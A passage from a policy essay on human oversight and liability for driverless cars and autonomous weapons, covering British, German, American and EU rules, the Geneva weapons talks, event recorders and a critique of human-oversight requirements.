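The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the government or to give it false information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured. A company in Britain that left a dragging out of its crash report, as Cruise did, could be prosecuted under a law written for that purpose. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame, as the NTSB does in the United States.

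Parliament passed all this in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. The government planned to start a permit scheme for pilot passenger services in spring 2026 and have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed cars without drivers in approved areas since July 2021, provided that a person called the technical supervisor is available. The supervisor can be far away and doesn't have to watch continuously. When a car cannot continue by itself, it has to stop in a minimal risk condition, propose manoeuvres and send enough data for the supervisor to judge them. The supervisor then approves one or switches the driving function off.

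To be approved in Germany, the car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor suggests and reject it if it would endanger people. American companies voluntarily promised Markey much the same thing.

The law divides responsibility among the manufacturer, the keeper and the supervisor. The manufacturer must show that the car meets the technical requirements. The keeper, usually the operating company, must maintain the car and ensure that someone acts as supervisor. The keeper also pays up to €10 million per accident for injuries, without anyone having to prove fault, and must carry insurance that covers the supervisor too. The supervisor must, among other duties, switch off the driving function promptly when the car signals that this is necessary, and can be liable for carelessness.

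German law is clearest about the decide stage, where the car proposes a manoeuvre and the person approves it. The Waymo agent's answer in Austin instead corrected the car's view of the scene, and the car then chose to move. A manufacturer could argue that such an answer is not a manoeuvre, so the duty to check manoeuvres does not apply. I think a German court would have good reason to reject this argument, because the answer had the same effect as an approval, but the law's wording does not rule it out.

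### American proposals and California's permits

The United States has no federal law on remote assistance. In March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he was preparing a bill with standards for where remote staff work, how they qualify, how long signals may take and what companies must report. He also urged the federal vehicle-safety regulator to investigate the companies' practices.

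The reporting rule would probably achieve the most, since all seven companies refused to tell him how often their staff intervene. The other rules address real concerns but probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake in Austin. The announcement doesn't mention rules on what an agent can see or how much a car may rely on one answer.

In practice, driverless-car companies answer mainly to the states. California requires a permit, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier. The DMV also cited the car that tried to get around the highway patrol and called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety".

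This was the second restriction of the year. The first followed similar incidents in May, and Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. The new one stays in place until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, which California's order does not cover.

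A permit differs from a trial or an accident inquiry because the regulator can act without finding the person who made the mistake or waiting for someone to get hurt. The DMV acted within a week of the Burlingame incident, while the NTSB expected to need one to two years for its school-bus report. A permit also puts the burden of proof on Waymo to show that its cars are ready, rather than on a victim to show that they were not.

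Waymo can reasonably reply that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles, and that nobody was hurt in the recent incidents. The order could cause injuries if people who would have taken a robotaxi on the freeway now drive themselves. But an average over all roads is weak evidence of how safe the cars are in the rare situation where people work on foot beside fast traffic. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that the software keeps changing, which means many of those miles were driven by versions no longer in use.

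The order is also broad, covering every freeway at every hour. California has a narrower measure for single violations. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The EU's AI Act excludes military systems. For American weapons, the main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

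The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called it a flexible term because no single level of human judgement suits every situation. The government added that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon and can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use it. So the directive doesn't require a person in the loop for each shot, although people often describe it that way.

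It does require the military to test a weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this in an urgent case. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attack, including systems much like the Patriot, don't need the review.

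The Pentagon's directive requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war. It therefore makes both the officials who approve the weapon and the commander who deploys it responsible. However, the directive is a department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### One target, a class of targets, or an area and a time

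A commander can approve an attack in several ways, and each leaves something different to the machine:

| The person approves | The person has settled | The machine settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One target | Which object to attack | How to reach it, and whether it is still tracking the same object |
| A class of targets | What kind of object to attack | Which objects belong to the class |
| An area and a time | Where and for how long the weapon may attack | When to attack and, within the approved class, what |

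Suppose a commander picks a radar truck on a screen and sends a drone that flies at 40 metres per second. If the truck is 12 km away, the drone takes five minutes to arrive, and somebody walking at an ordinary pace can cover 420 m in that time. By then, the commander's check that no civilians were near the truck is five minutes old, and nobody repeats it unless the drone sends back pictures and somebody can still call it off.

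When a weapon is used against a class of targets, the commander approves a description, such as "air-defence radars", and software compares each object with it. The commander may never learn which object the weapon is about to hit. The most important decision therefore moves to the sense stage, and if the software wrongly classifies an object as a match, the weapon attacks it.

Limits on area and time don't make the classification any better, but they limit how often it can go wrong. Say ten civilian vehicles cross the area during a half-hour mission, and the software mistakes one in a thousand for a radar. (These figures are invented.) Over 200 missions, the expected number of mistakes is:

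200 × 10 / 1,000 = 2

If the area is five times as large and the mission lasts four times as long, with the same density of traffic, the figure rises to 40, because the same software has 20 times as many chances to be wrong. A commander who sets a small area and a short time therefore has considerable control over the risk without choosing each target. That control depends on knowing both the traffic and the error rate, and both can change overnight in a war.

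### The positions on a weapons treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has called since 2021 for binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants to ban those whose effects nobody can predict well enough and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, as well as human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. The ICRC would therefore allow some weapons that choose among targets, such as a system that shoots down incoming missiles.

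Many states want a treaty along similar lines. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for one in November 2026, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), and campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. These states argue that the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that make targeting decisions.

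The United States prefers voluntary norms, while Russia holds that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried.

Russia is right that the law of war already applies. A commander may not attack civilians or use a weapon indiscriminately, whatever software it runs. But that law does not specify how much a commander must know about each target or how long an approval remains valid. A treaty could specify both, but it would not bind the main arms producers if they refused to join. That is probably the best argument for a weaker text that they might accept.

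### The Geneva decision

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a treaty. From 2023, their group of experts had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

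The draft text's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" combines the American term with the one that treaty supporters prefer. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a campaign group's record of the talks, describes one delegation that wanted to prohibit any system that does not allow for such control. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 member states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, which is just over half the membership and far from consensus.

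On 21 November, after arguing overnight about a few words, the members gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The members will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss chair called the decision a significant achievement, but the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument at once. Three days later, in *ICRC president*, Spoljaric (2026) told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

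The new mandate is a small step forward because the experts now have to write an instrument instead of a list of its possible parts. It creates no duties yet. Reuters reports that some observers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where a majority could go ahead without the objectors. States made the treaties on landmines and cluster bombs that way, and the United States and Russia have joined neither.

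### What recorders store

Whichever of these rules applies, no one can show who made a choice unless something recorded it. The crash recorder in an ordinary car stores speed, braking and similar measurements for a few seconds around an impact. The standard American version covers the last five seconds before it. Uber's software first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, so such a recorder would have missed that moment. It also would not have stored the software's changing classifications of her. The NTSB used the test car's much fuller logs. American regulators have since adopted a 20-second window for future cars, which would be long enough to include the first detection, but the recorders would still not store the classifications.

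Cars that can drive themselves need another kind of recorder. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, the car has to log when:

- the system switches on or off
- the car asks the driver to take over
- the driver overrides the system
- the car begins an emergency manoeuvre or a minimal risk manoeuvre.

An investigator can tell from this who was supposed to be driving at a given second, but not why the car did what it did.

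Germany's law goes further for cars without drivers. The keeper has to store data including the times when a supervisor approved a manoeuvre, any commands and information sent to the car, the quality of the connection, the software version and the weather. The duty applies to accidents, near misses and interventions by the supervisor. Such a record would include the agent's "No" in Austin, but the law does not specifically list the picture the agent was looking at.

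In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, to continuously store its sensor readings and relevant internal states. No law requires the full design. A draft standard they published with colleagues in 2022, for robots that interact with people, covers sensor data, actuator commands and control decisions. The group also planned to stage accidents, with volunteers playing the victim, witnesses and investigators, to test whether the records were useful.

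Continuous recording has a clear advantage over event-triggered recording, which works only if the robot detects the event. If a cart brushes past somebody it never detected, an event-triggered recorder stores nothing. But continuous recording costs more and intrudes more on privacy, especially for a household robot with cameras.

When a robot uses a learned policy, engineers can tell very little about why it acted from the numbers inside its neural network alone. A useful record would let them rerun the decision, so it needs the exact images, the instruction, the model version and, if the policy draws its movements at random, the random numbers it used.

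### What a log needs to show who chose

The Machinery Regulation will require machines with self-learning control systems to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The AI Act's logging rule is more general, but logs from systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features must show who verified each match. Legislators did not write an equivalent requirement for robots.

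Here is a log that would distinguish the person's choice from the machine's, for a cart that meets a dark shape in an aisle (all invented):

| Time | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 14:03:10.0 | Cart stopped. Chance of a person: 40 per cent. Question sent to supervisor |
| 14:03:10.4 | Picture displayed to supervisor (copy saved). Eleven requests waiting |
| 14:03:13.1 | Supervisor answers "No" |
| 14:03:13.3 | Answer received. Chance of a person set to zero under rule 12, which the lead engineer approved on 3 March |
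| 14:03:13.4 | Cart moves off |

An investigator with only the third line would blame the supervisor. The second line shows that she had 2.7 seconds between seeing the picture and answering, while a queue was building up, and the saved copy of the picture shows whether anyone could have recognised a person in it. The fourth line shows that an engineer had told the cart to treat her answer as certain, so it moved when she misread the picture. If supervisors are wrong one time in twenty, the chance that a person was there was still about 3 per cent after her answer, far above the 0.5 per cent at which this cart should stop.

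The log also needs to record what the machine would have done if the operator had not answered, since silence blocks the action under an approval rule but allows it under a veto. The clocks used for the log have to agree as well, because a half-second difference can make a button press appear to come after a collision when it came before.

Someone outside the company must then be able to read the log. Under the Machinery Regulation, decision data serves only to show national authorities that the machine complies, so an injured electrician could not use that rule to demand it. She may be able to get it under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into effect by 9 December 2026 for products sold after that date. The directive counts software as a product and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes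 that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes the case too hard to prove, so a company that keeps no useful records may be at a disadvantage too.

Detailed logs carry a risk for the people they record. If a company logs every click by its supervisors but nothing about its engineers' decisions, it can use the logs to find operator error but not much else.

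### Can oversight rules make a bad system acceptable?

The policy scholar Ben Green argues that many oversight rules do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, such as those used to assess defendants or benefit claims. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't oversee algorithms as these policies require. They often fail to recognise wrong recommendations, and they override correct ones.

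Green argues that the rules then cause two further problems. They legitimise systems that agencies should not have adopted, because a worrying algorithm seems acceptable once a person has the final say. They also shift responsibility, since the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could review both.

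Green was writing about office decisions, but the objection applies well to robots too. A warehouse operator whose cart cannot reliably detect people might add an approval button and call the system supervised. Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias is open to the same criticism, because knowing about the bias does not remove it.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and developers to manage their risks, so a person's presence does not excuse a faulty detector. Human oversight also covers situations that no test anticipated. For example, a remote employee can move a stopped car out of a live lane, and a law that dropped the oversight requirement because people are bad at vigilance would lose that benefit. Green objects to agencies relying on people without checking that their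 oversight works, but he doesn't propose removing people from these decisions either.

I find the objection convincing against rules that only require someone to be present, but much weaker against rules that specify what that person must be able to do. Germany's law is closer to the second kind. It doesn't depend on anyone watching, because the car must stop by itself and refuse dangerous instructions. But even this law doesn't require anyone to measure how often supervisors approve something they should have rejected.

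A warehouse could measure this cheaply by slipping a picture of a mannequin without a vest into one request in every hundred and counting how often the supervisor recognises a person. If she catches 95 per cent, her answer is useful and the engineers know how much weight to give it. If she catches half, an inspector can use that figure to show that her approval is not a safeguard, regardless of what is recorded next to her name in the log.
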